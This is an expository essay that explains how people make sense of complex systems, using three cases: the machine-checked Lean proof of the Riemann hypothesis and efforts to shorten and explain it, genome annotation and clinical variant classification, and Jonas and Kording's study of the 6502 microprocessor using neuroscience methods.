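In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that the machine-checked Lean code is not even an incomplete proof. They say a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony, because in principle a reader can go through it alone and see that it holds. It therefore has to be intelligible and contain ideas that mathematicians can pass on to one another. The seventeen million lines of Lean meet neither requirement, so on this view they certify the hypothesis without proving it.

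The argument about testimony is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians who used the classification were also trusting its experts. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann archive, which arguably requires less trust in other people, though it still requires trust in software. But De Toffoli and Duede's case rests mainly on intelligibility, and on that point they are plainly right about the archive as Alpöge released it.

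Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page claimed proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that people using AI models pointed out problems within about eight hours. A group of about ninety people with coding agents then translated the proof into Lean. McBurnett writes that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo's manuscript was written in a form mathematicians can learn from, but it did not prove the theorem.

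Others think the proof is unintelligible only for now. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument enormously, and plans to write it up properly and give talks. He takes real difficulty in a proof as a sign that mathematicians are still using the wrong concepts, so he sees the code as a place to look for better ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also expected people to extract the ideas, but thought it would take years.

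The two sides disagree partly about whether the archive deserves to be called a proof. Either way, the checks leave no serious doubt that the theorem is true. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can get ideas out of code like this, which people can test.

### Shortening the proof

Volunteers started the rh-trim project to map and shrink the archive. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories Mathlib had never contained. When the volunteers deleted everything the final theorem did not use, they removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

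Rewriting the proof worked far better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two new versions that prove the same five theorems. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and is meant for people to read, with documentation and a guide. An ordinary computer can compile the new proof in an hour or two, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. By the next day, the compact version had passed all six kernels Rubinstein tried, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

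So nearly every line of the original was in use, yet more than 99% of them were unnecessary. Deleting unused code could not have shortened it much, because most of its length came from roundabout arguments that did lead to the result. At 76,000 lines, the compact version is shorter than the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

Jay estimates that the compact version would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but he bases this on the 250,000-page figure, which was a joke. The same arithmetic with 60,000 pages gives about 310. Neither estimate is very reliable, because compact code fits more into each line.

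### Recovering the argument

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician, built an online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), that divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. The broad route has three steps:

1. A certain sum over primes stays below a limit, only slightly larger than the square root of *x*, throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
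2. A zero to the right of the critical line would be incompatible with that limit, so there are none.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either, apart from the known exceptions.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. In the note, Alpöge traces the approach to Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point of a curve. Because a polynomial can have only a limited number of zeros, this limits how many points the curve can have. With ordinary whole numbers, "zero many times over" has no obvious meaning. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning a function with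 one kind of symmetry into a function with another.

Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, which reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the classical language of number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright, but it works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. A number theorist can now study one hypothesis separately, much as contributors to the Liquid Tensor Experiment could pick a lemma from the blueprint.

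By the end of November, Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, according to McBurnett. Jimmie Adriazola at Arizona State University had used Claude to draft a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. In ten days, people with AI tools had recovered the proof's route, its main idea and the location of the hard part, but they did not yet have a complete argument that a mathematician could follow.

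No kernel checks these explanations, and AI systems wrote much of the text. Torres describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof OpenAI released for a problem about fluid flow does not match the accompanying written proof. An explanation of the Riemann proof could likewise differ from the code and still read well. The atlas links its steps to particular lines of Lean so that readers can check for such mismatches.

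Early evidence also suggests that the method can be reused. Within ten days of the announcement, Axiom had extended it to zeta functions for families of other number systems, although its result assumes three published theorems.

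## Genomics: reading a genome that nobody designed

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion letters of DNA (A, C, G or T). It contains about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins. The instructions themselves take up less than 2% of the letters. Other stretches of DNA control when and in which tissues a gene is active, and nobody has found a use for much of the rest.

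People make chips, programs and formal proofs for a purpose. Even the 17 million lines of the Riemann archive led to a short statement that people could read. The genome has no specification, no manual and no designer to ask. It formed through random mutations over billions of years, and natural selection removed many of the harmful ones. An engineer can test whether an adder adds, but geneticists first have to find out what a stretch of DNA does. They do this by studying what happens when it changes and whether other species have kept it.

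### A shared map

Thousands of laboratories can work on the same genome because they number its positions the same way. The reference genome is an agreed sequence in which each letter is identified by a chromosome and a number, such as position 47,239,296 on chromosome 1. The Human Genome Project published a draft in 2001, and another consortium filled the last large gaps, about 8% of the sequence, in 2022. Most of the older reference came from a few anonymous donors, so a letter that differs from it is not necessarily a fault. The numbering shifts between versions, so a recorded position is ambiguous unless the record states which version it uses.

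Researchers attach annotations to these addresses. An annotation records what a stretch of DNA is or does, for example "exon 7 of the gene CC2D2A". (Exons are the pieces of a gene that cells keep when they make a protein, and introns are the pieces between them that cells cut out.) A genome browser displays the annotations in rows alongside the sequence, much as an online map shows roads and bus stops in separate layers. A researcher can zoom in on one gene and see what other laboratories have recorded there without knowing anyone who works in them.

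To find out what an unfamiliar gene does, researchers usually start with a similarity search. A program compares the gene's sequence with millions of others from many species. If it closely matches a studied yeast gene, the two probably descend from a common ancestor and may still do the same job. The program gives each match an E-value, which is the number of matches at least as good that would be expected by chance in a database of that size. A match with an E-value of 10⁻²⁰ is almost certainly not a coincidence, while one with an E-value of 1 is very weak evidence that the genes are related.

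Researchers also need to use the same words. People who studied flies, yeast and mice once had different names for the same process, so a computer could not combine their results. In 1998 the teams behind three databases launched the Gene Ontology, a controlled vocabulary in which each term has a definition and a place under more general terms. It describes a gene's product in three ways. Haemoglobin, for example, carries oxygen (its molecular function), takes part in oxygen transport (the larger process) and belongs to the haemoglobin complex (its location). Each annotation has a code that shows whether it is based on an experiment or was inferred by a program.

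A gene annotation such as "oxygen transport" is an abstraction that a doctor can use without knowing the chemistry. But it is less reliable than a software module's interface, because it is only someone's best account of what evolution produced. The gene may also do other jobs that nobody has recorded.

### Interpreting one patient's variants

A recent case shows how geneticists use these records. *Functional Validation of a CC2D2A Non-Canonical Splice-Site Variant Supports Prenatal Molecular Testing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in Beijing with Joubert syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development. She had poor coordination, weak muscle tone and a mild intellectual disability, and a brain scan showed the malformation that defines the syndrome. Faults in any of more than 40 genes can cause the syndrome, and for nearly all of these genes, a child becomes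 ill only if both copies are faulty.

The team sequenced the protein-coding parts of the girl's genome and her parents' genomes. Software matched the sequenced fragments to the reference genome and listed the differences, usually tens of thousands of them. The team then checked these against several databases, including gnomAD, which records how common each variant is in the general population, and ClinVar, which collects laboratories' judgements about which variants cause disease. Two variants stood out, both in CC2D2A, a gene that cells need to build cilia, the tiny antenna-like structures on their surfaces. The girl had inherited one from each parent, and neither appeared in the population databases.

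Her father's variant replaces one of the protein's building blocks with another. Her mother's variant is in an intron, five letters before exon 7. Cells recognise the end of an intron partly by the letters AG, and the variant changes this intron's ending from ATATAG to AGATAG. If the cell cut after the new AG, four extra letters (ATAG) would stay in the message. Cells read the message three letters at a time, so every later group would be wrong, and a stop signal would soon end the protein early.

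At first the team could not classify either variant. Software predicted that the mother's variant would disrupt the cutting, but that prediction was not enough to classify it. The team put exons 6 to 8 into human cells in a dish, with and without the variant, and read the resulting messages. Every message they sequenced from the variant version contained the four extra letters. The girl's blood had both normal and faulty messages, as expected in someone with one normal copy of that stretch. Her mother's blood also had both, and her father's had only normal ones.

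Laboratories weigh such findings by rules that American professional bodies published in 2015, often with a points system that other researchers added later. Teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation for Medical Education and Research (2026) list the points: 8 for very strong evidence of harm, 4 for strong, 2 for moderate and 1 for supporting, with negative points for evidence that a variant is harmless. The system starts from a 10% chance that the variant causes disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08. The totals then work out as follows:

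| Points | Classification | Implied chance that the variant causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | over 99% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90 to 99% |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance | 10 to 81% |
| −5 to −1 | Likely benign | 0.3 to 5% |
| −6 or less | Benign | under 0.2% |

The mother's variant scored 8 points for the experiments and 1 for its absence from the population databases. A total of 9 points classifies it as likely pathogenic, with an implied chance of about 99% that it is pathogenic. The team dropped the point for the software's prediction because the experiments had tested the same effect, and keeping the point would have meant counting that effect twice.

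The father's variant earned 1 point for its absence from the databases, 1 for software predictions, and 2 because it occurred in a patient whose other copy of the gene had a likely pathogenic variant. The total of 4 points classifies it as uncertain, with about a 68% probability of being pathogenic. When the mother became pregnant again, her doctors explained that finding both variants in the fetus would not settle the diagnosis. The fetus had both, and a scan at 26 weeks showed the same brain malformation.

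Databases and programs reduced billions of letters to two candidates. For each variant, the team then had to weigh two or three pieces of evidence, which is well within one person's working memory. None of this required anyone to understand the genome, or even one whole gene.

Often there is too little evidence to tell whether a variant causes disease. *Jeffrey’s Insights* reports that in a testing programme for inherited immune disorders, 22.7% of 5,991 patients received a diagnosis, while 50.2% received a report that contained only uncertain variants. Rarity is weak evidence that a variant causes disease, because everyone has rare variants. According to *SCN9A should not be considered an epilepsy gene*, a person has on average 27 variants in protein-coding DNA that do not appear in the gnomAD database, which helps explain why absence from a database earns a variant only one point.

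Classifications also change. In *Systematic reassessment of reported variants in individuals with suspicion of Alport spectrum*, researchers applied the 2015 rules to 80 variants that one laboratory had earlier reported as causing kidney disease, and moved 10 of them to "uncertain". The professional bodies are now preparing new points-based rules. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of them.

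### A cell with 473 genes

The human genome might be hard to understand simply because it is so big. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in effect tested that idea by building a bacterium with as few genes as they could.

In 2010 a team made a synthetic genome with 901 genes, closely copied from the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*, and put it into a living cell. They then designed a smaller genome from what biologists already knew about which genes a cell needs, but it did not produce a living cell, as *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* recounts. So they turned to trial and error, inserting a piece of DNA at random places in the genome and checking which cells survived. The insertion usually broke the gene it landed in. They found 432 genes that the cell could easily do without and 240 that were never broken in a surviving cell.

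The result was JCVI-syn3.0, which Hutchison and colleagues (2016) presented in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*. It has 473 genes and divides about every three hours. Researchers could not give a specific function for 149 of them. For 84 of those, they knew the general kind of function, such as the type of reaction the product catalyzed, and for the other 65 they knew nothing useful. The cell dies or grows badly without most of these genes, though *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) notes that the builders kept a few spare ones for convenience.

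Ten years later, the number of unexplained genes has fallen to about 40. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) began with 56 genes that still had no informative annotation after earlier work. Searches for related sequences and for proteins with similar predicted shapes found informative matches for 16 of them. The figure of 40 is approximate because other groups have proposed functions for some of those genes, and because all 16 matches are predictions that nobody has yet tested in the cell.

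Knowing the rest of the system can help identify what a gene does. Models of the cell's chemistry had shown that the cell has the genes to process certain sugars, but nobody knew which gene lets it take them in. One of the 56 closely matches a family of transporters, with E-values around 10⁻²⁰, so it is now a candidate for the missing transporter.

Other matches are even more puzzling. Many bacteria have pairs of genes that make a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antitoxin, and a cell that loses the antitoxin usually dies. JCVI-syn3.0 has an antitoxin gene but not the matching toxin, which its builders removed, yet the cell grows poorly if the antitoxin gene is disrupted. Two essential genes resemble toxin genes but seem to have lost the parts that make a toxin work. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that damage to some of these genes may matter only because it also disturbs a neighbouring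 gene. That could explain one of the two toxin-like genes but not the other.

A programmer who deletes a module can usually assume that the modules stored next to it will keep working. Biologists can't assume the same of genes in an evolved genome, so even a clear experimental result ("the cell dies without this gene") may not reveal what the gene is for. They need more experiments on particular genes. The difficulty has little to do with human memory, since the genome is only about half a million letters long and a person could read through its 473 genes in a day.

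### Errors that spread by copying

Biologists have tested only a small fraction of the genes in public databases. Programs labeled most of the others by their similarity to genes that already had labels, which lets mistakes spread. Suppose a laboratory shows that protein A breaks down a certain sugar. A program finds that B resembles A and gives it the same label. Later, C gets the label because it resembles B, even though it is only distantly related to A and acts on something else. This can happen because similarity is not transitive, unlike the logical implications that the Equational Theories Project chained together.

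*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how often databases mislabelled the functions of enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. It covered 37 families of enzymes whose functions experiments had established well enough to judge the labels. Swiss-Prot, which people curate by hand, had almost no wrong labels for most families. In three large databases that relied mainly on programs, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups to which the families belonged. In most of the errors, the program had correctly identified a protein's broad group but then assigned it a more specific function without enough evidence.

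Those families were not a random sample, and the methods have improved since. But Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations*, found a similar problem with a more direct test. They screened 122 representative proteins from a single enzyme class in the laboratory for the labelled activity. They inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class were mislabelled, and that the proportion had grown over time. Across all classes in the same database, nearly 18% of sequences bore no resemblance to any protein shown to belong in their class.

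Gene databases have no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel, so somebody has to check an annotation by making the protein and seeing what it does. The evidence codes in the Gene Ontology at least let a careful user separate tested annotations from those carried over from other genes.

### Twelve thousand variants for height

Joubert syndrome results from damage to a single gene, so doctors can look for one cause. Most differences between people do not come from a single gene. To study height, researchers take a common variant, compare the average height of people with zero, one or two copies of it, and repeat this for about a million other variants. Because so many comparisons would otherwise produce thousands of false alarms, they accept only results that would occur by chance less than once in 20 million tests.

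*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 common variants linked to height. On average, each variant shifts a person's height by roughly a millimetre. Together they account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, who made up most of the sample, but only 10 to 20% among people of other ancestries.

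Predicting height from these variants is easy. A computer multiplies each variant's effect by the number of copies a person has and adds up the results. The sum has thousands of variables but hardly any interactions, so nobody has to think about several variables at once, as people did in Halford's experiment. But even someone who memorized all 12,111 effects would not know from them how any of the variants makes a person taller.

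In *An Expanded View of Complex Traits*, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) proposed an explanation for such long lists, which they called the omnigenic model. In this model, each trait has a modest number of core genes that affect it directly. But genes regulate one another through dense networks, so almost any other gene that is active in the relevant cells slightly alters the activity of a core gene. These peripheral genes far outnumber the core genes, and their tiny effects add up to most of the inherited variation. If the model is right, a complete list of the variants behind a trait would consist mostly of variants that affect genes with no special connection to it.

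Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018) replied in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*. They objected that nobody had a clear way to tell core genes from peripheral ones, and that the effects of genes may range gradually from large to small. People with the same diagnosis may also have developed the disease through different biological processes, in which case there may be no single set of core genes to find. They thought older models, in which very many genes each contribute a little, fitted the data just as well.

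The height study is relevant to this dispute but doesn't settle it. Boyle and colleagues had estimated that most 100,000-letter stretches of the genome contain a variant that affects height. Yengo and colleagues found that their variants cluster in about 21% of the genome, which accounts for nearly all the variation in height that common variants can explain. The variants are therefore less widespread than the omnigenic model suggested, but still far too widespread to read as a simple mechanism. They also tend to lie near genes in which rare mutations cause severe growth disorders, so some of them do point to genes with a direct role in height.

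### Predictions from sequence models

Most of the variants in studies like this lie outside protein-coding DNA, where geneticists find it hardest to say what a change does. They have begun to use neural networks for the purpose. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, describe a model from Google DeepMind that learned from laboratory measurements of human and mouse cells. A geneticist uses it on a variant as follows:

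1. The model receives a million letters of DNA around the variant's position.
2. It predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement along that stretch, such as how much of each gene's message liver cells would produce.
3. The geneticist changes the one letter and runs the model again.
4. The difference between the two sets of predictions is the variant's estimated effect.

This takes less than a second on a suitable chip. AlphaGenome equalled or beat the best available model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting variants' effects. One test was to predict whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. With the cut-off set so that 90% of predictions were right, AlphaGenome made predictions for 41% of the variants, compared with 19% for the previous best model.

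Researchers can look for possible mechanisms by changing a DNA sequence and seeing how AlphaGenome's predictions change. Some patients with a form of leukaemia have a small insertion of DNA near a gene called TAL1. The model correctly predicted that the insertion would make the gene more active. Researchers then used the model to score every possible single-letter change nearby, and found that its prediction depended on a short sequence, created by the insertion, to which a protein called MYB can attach. Laboratory work had already established that mechanism in 2014. The prediction also depended on a second short sequence whose role is unknown, and only an experiment can show whether it matters.

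AlphaGenome is weaker on control regions more than 100,000 letters from their gene, and on differences between tissues. Avsec and colleagues also say that it is of limited use for studying traits such as height. It predicts what happens to molecules in a cell, while a trait also depends on development, the environment and what each gene does in the body.

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of organisms, without laboratory measurements. Like a language model, Evo 2 estimates the probability of each next letter. To score a variant, a researcher compares the probabilities it gives to the normal and altered sequences. A much lower probability for the altered sequence suggests that evolution has tended to avoid such changes, so the variant may be harmful. The score does not show what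 would go wrong or in which organ.

Evo 2's developers report accurate predictions for several kinds of variant, including some in the breast cancer gene BRCA1. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of one gene behind a blood vessel disorder, found that Evo 2 did less well there. On the 39 variants that all the tools scored, Evo 2 ranked a randomly chosen harmful variant above a harmless one 71% of the time, compared with 94% for AlphaMissense, which specialises in changes to proteins. The study used a smaller version of Evo 2, and only 11 of the variants were harmless, so the exact gap is uncertain.

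Researchers have also found signals inside Evo 2 that match known biological features, such as the boundaries between exons and introns. One signal seemed to mark the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into bacteria. Another team tested that signal on new genomes, and *LAMBDA* reports that it worked cleanly in some and gave mostly noise in others.

Geneticists mainly use predictions like these to decide what to test. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* used AlphaGenome to score variants affecting a blood-group gene, then followed up with laboratory work. In the Joubert case, a software prediction counted for one of the six points needed to classify a variant as "likely pathogenic". Tests of a patient's own RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's message, count for much more. In *Utility of Targeted RNA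 Analysis in Neurogenetic Disorders*, confirming that a variant disrupted the message allowed laboratories to upgrade its classification in 18 of 21 cases.

A laboratory that tested only the variants its software flagged would miss some that have an effect. *Variant-specific RNA testing resolves variants of uncertain significance in exome testing* (O'Neill, VanNoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who developed seizures, poor coordination and cognitive changes in their early fifties. SpliceAI, a widely used prediction program, scored the patient's variant 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning almost no chance of an effect. The laboratory tested it anyway because other variants at the same site were known to cause a similar disease. More than half of the gene's RNA messages were faulty.

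## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Biologists often find out what a part does by breaking it and seeing what goes wrong, as the builders of the minimal cell did with its genes. They can rarely check whether the resulting explanation is right, because nobody knows the right one in advance. One way to test these methods is to try them on a machine that engineers already understand.

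### The radio that stayed broken

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, tried this as a thought experiment in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). His example was a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly as many as the molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

Lazebnik's imaginary biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. They find that the music stops without one long metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds radios that work without it but need a graphite object. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. An engineer would presumably recognise the two objects as aerials for different wavebands.

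The biologists end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. They can use it to fix a radio with a burnt-out part, because that part looks different from the one in a working radio. They will probably fail if several parts are out of tune, because those parts look normal and have normal connections.

Lazebnik thought engineers do better because they have a formal language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the quantities that matter, so any trained engineer reads it the same way, spots familiar modules such as an amplifier, and can calculate what the circuit will do. Biologists tend to draw a diagram with a favourite protein in the middle and arrows to everything else, and it seldom allows a calculation. He also thought a shared formal language makes up for the small number of variables one brain can track, because it lets many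 ordinary people combine their efforts to understand systems above a certain size, which otherwise only a genius could understand.

Lazebnik argued by analogy in the essay and never ran the experiment. J. W. Brown told a similar story, also without running the experiment, in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014). In Brown's story, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, without learning how a computer works.

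### A chip in place of an animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 had stripped the casing off several of these chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. The resulting simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it was accurate enough to run the original Atari games.

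Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards a good explanation that was already known, because most computer science students learn it. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to an arithmetic unit and storing the sum in a register. The arithmetic unit contains adders, built from gates and transistors.

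### What each analysis returned

**Connections.** Many neuroscientists hope for a complete map of a brain's wiring, and Jonas and Kording had such a map for the chip. They ran a program that sorts transistors into types by their position and connections. They had already tried it on the region around three of the chip's registers in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). The program found groups that a chip designer would recognise. One group stored bits, two mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another connected the registers to the shared wires that carry data around the chip.

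This was probably the most successful of the analyses, but the program's groups contain no information about instructions. An engineer would also explain that each register holds one eight-bit number, and that the current instruction determines when the register takes a number from the shared wires or puts one on them.

Neuroscientists learn from brain injuries, so Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on. They then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

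| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| No game failed | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Donkey Kong is a program stored in memory outside the processor, and nothing on the chip is specific to it. A transistor can still look like a "Donkey Kong transistor" if disabling it stops only that game. Jonas and Kording found such transistors and described their finding as "grossly misleading". Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 from the seventh binary digit to the eighth when the chip adds two numbers. If only Donkey Kong happens to need that carry before its first frame, disabling the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. An engineer would call the transistor part of an adder and would expect a payroll program to need it too.

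Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to make no difference may be needed for instructions that none of the three games uses so early on.

**Tuning curves.** To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers vary a stimulus, such as the angle of a line on a screen, and plot how often the neuron fires. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses. The paper displays five of them, and the chip's design shows that none is directly involved in setting the brightness. Their activity probably varies with brightness because both the chip's work and the picture change from one stage of the game to the next. An engineer would instead trace what feeds into each transistor and what it controls.

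Jonas and Kording measured which of 64 transistors switched on together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet the group behaved very differently from 64 independent transistors. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in groups of neurons and often hope it will show how neurons interact. In the chip, the clock and the current instruction determine which transistors switch together, but neither was apparent from the statistics.

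Brain scanners and many electrodes measure the combined activity of large numbers of neurons. The equivalent measurement for the chip is the average amount of transistor switching in each area. It showed rhythms that differed between areas and looked much like those of a brain. These rhythms are by-products of the computation, and an engineer explaining the chip would have no reason to mention them.

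The researchers also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. Someone without the circuit diagram could not have told the true links from the false one.

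Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of six signals that vary over time. They then compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that sets whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. All three are real and important, but they show when the chip does things and reveal little about what it computes. The researchers could identify them only because they had the 25 known signals for comparison.

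### A small system with complete data

Neither the size of the system nor gaps in the data, which people usually blame for such failures, can explain them here. The AMD accelerator described earlier has about 90 million times as many transistors as the 6502. The 6502 also has no random noise, and Jonas and Kording could record every part of it and repeat any experiment.

The limits of human memory do not explain the failure either. Students understand this chip by learning one level at a time, and the results were small enough to grasp (four counts, a handful of curves and six signals). These summaries explained almost nothing even though they were short, which is a different problem from the one that worries Hendrycks and Hiscott, that a faithful explanation of an AI model would be too long for a person to take in.

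Jonas and Kording concluded that their main problem was not knowing what to look for. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. They would also have learned more by choosing the program. If the chip had only repeated one addition, for example, most of the transistors whose loss mattered would have been involved in adding. They kept to the games because biologists cannot load a program of their choice into an animal.

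Biology has a similar gap. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), point out that biologists have a complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still cannot fully explain how the wiring produces the worm's behaviour. The worm is weaker evidence than the chip, though, because its neurons are much less predictable than transistors.

### Is the comparison fair?

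Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that some neuroscientists who heard Jonas present the experiment at a workshop said they had thought of the same idea years before, while others accused the pair of attacking a straw man.

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond differently to the same situation at different times, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. As Jonas and Kording argue, several of these differences should make the chip easier to study. A method that struggles with a predictable chip seems unlikely to do better on a less predictable brain.

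Sejnowski's best point is that a processor runs whatever program it receives, whereas a brain stores what it has learned in its own connections. Donkey Kong was not stored in the 6502's transistors, so studying them could not have revealed it, but studying neurons might well reveal a memory or a skill. The removal and tuning experiments may therefore be less misleading in a brain than they were in the chip. The same would apply to a neural network, which stores what it has learned in its weights.

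Krakauer and colleagues agree with the paper's conclusion but object to how it used the games. They argue that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing hardly counts as behaviour, so the recordings were complete in detail but covered a very narrow range of situations. They doubt that recording a whole game would have helped, because the researchers would still have had no hypothesis to test. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with how objects move in the game, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip implements each of these.

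Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to understand a microprocessor does not mean that a whole field, after decades of developing specialised tools and theories, will fail to understand the brain. That seems right, and Jonas and Kording say they tested a "naïve use" of standard methods. The experiment shows that those methods can produce plausible results without leading to an explanation, but it cannot show that no method would lead to one.

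### Searching for adders

Later researchers have done better, although on other systems. One improvement is to disable several parts at once. Suppose either of two transistors can pass on a signal. Disabling either one alone has no effect, so both look useless, even though the chip fails if both are disabled.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested this on a small neural network that played Space Invaders and averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They disabled each neuron and connection separately and then in many combinations. From the combinations they calculated each part's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the score across the different groups of parts it could work with. Each of the two transistors above would get half the credit. Removing one particular neuron alone hardly affected the score,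 but across the combinations it was the most important neuron. Cutting only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single cut. The connection presumably limited the neuron's activity, and without that limit the neuron hurt play more than its removal did.

Ranking parts by importance does not explain how they work together. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter standard, in which a summary of a circuit must preserve both its answers and how it computes them.

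Engineers who take apart unfamiliar chips often meet that standard, at least for parts of a chip. Like Jonas and Kording, they start with a bare wiring diagram, though usually one of gates rather than transistors. *Highway to HAL* (2019) explains that such a diagram has no labels and no boundaries between modules. But the engineers know what chips usually contain, and they search for it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of this work, describes how they can find and confirm an adder:

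1. They look for chains of gates that could pass a carry from one digit to the next.
2. They work out the order of the input wires. The lowest digit of a number can affect every digit of a sum (0111 + 0001 = 1000), while the highest affects hardly any, so the wire that influences the most outputs is probably the lowest digit.
3. They use formal verification to confirm that the circuit is equivalent to an adder.

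In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), engineers used this approach on a chip design from an iPhone. They first identified the groups of wires that carry whole numbers. The control logic was too tangled to understand by reading, so they simulated the chip with signals recorded from the real device to see which operations it performed on those numbers and when. This gave them a description of the chip's algorithm. Jonas and Kording had equally detailed recordings, but these engineers already knew which wires formed a number.

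Some of the methods existed well before 2017. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites examples going back to 1999. Jonas and Kording left these methods out because they were testing what neuroscientists do, and the methods depend on knowing how people design chips.

Neuroscientists have occasionally had a similar advantage. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress suggested how an animal could tell where a sound comes from. Nerve fibres would delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts, and certain cells would fire only when both signals arrived together. The direction of the sound would determine which cell fired. Krakauer and colleagues report that researchers later found largely this arrangement in barn owls, and doubt that anyone would have understood the circuit without the theory. Gerbils locate sounds in a different way.

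No such theory exists for most of the brain. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) see a related weakness in research on AI models, much of which maps functions onto internal parts before anyone has worked out exactly what problem the model is solving.

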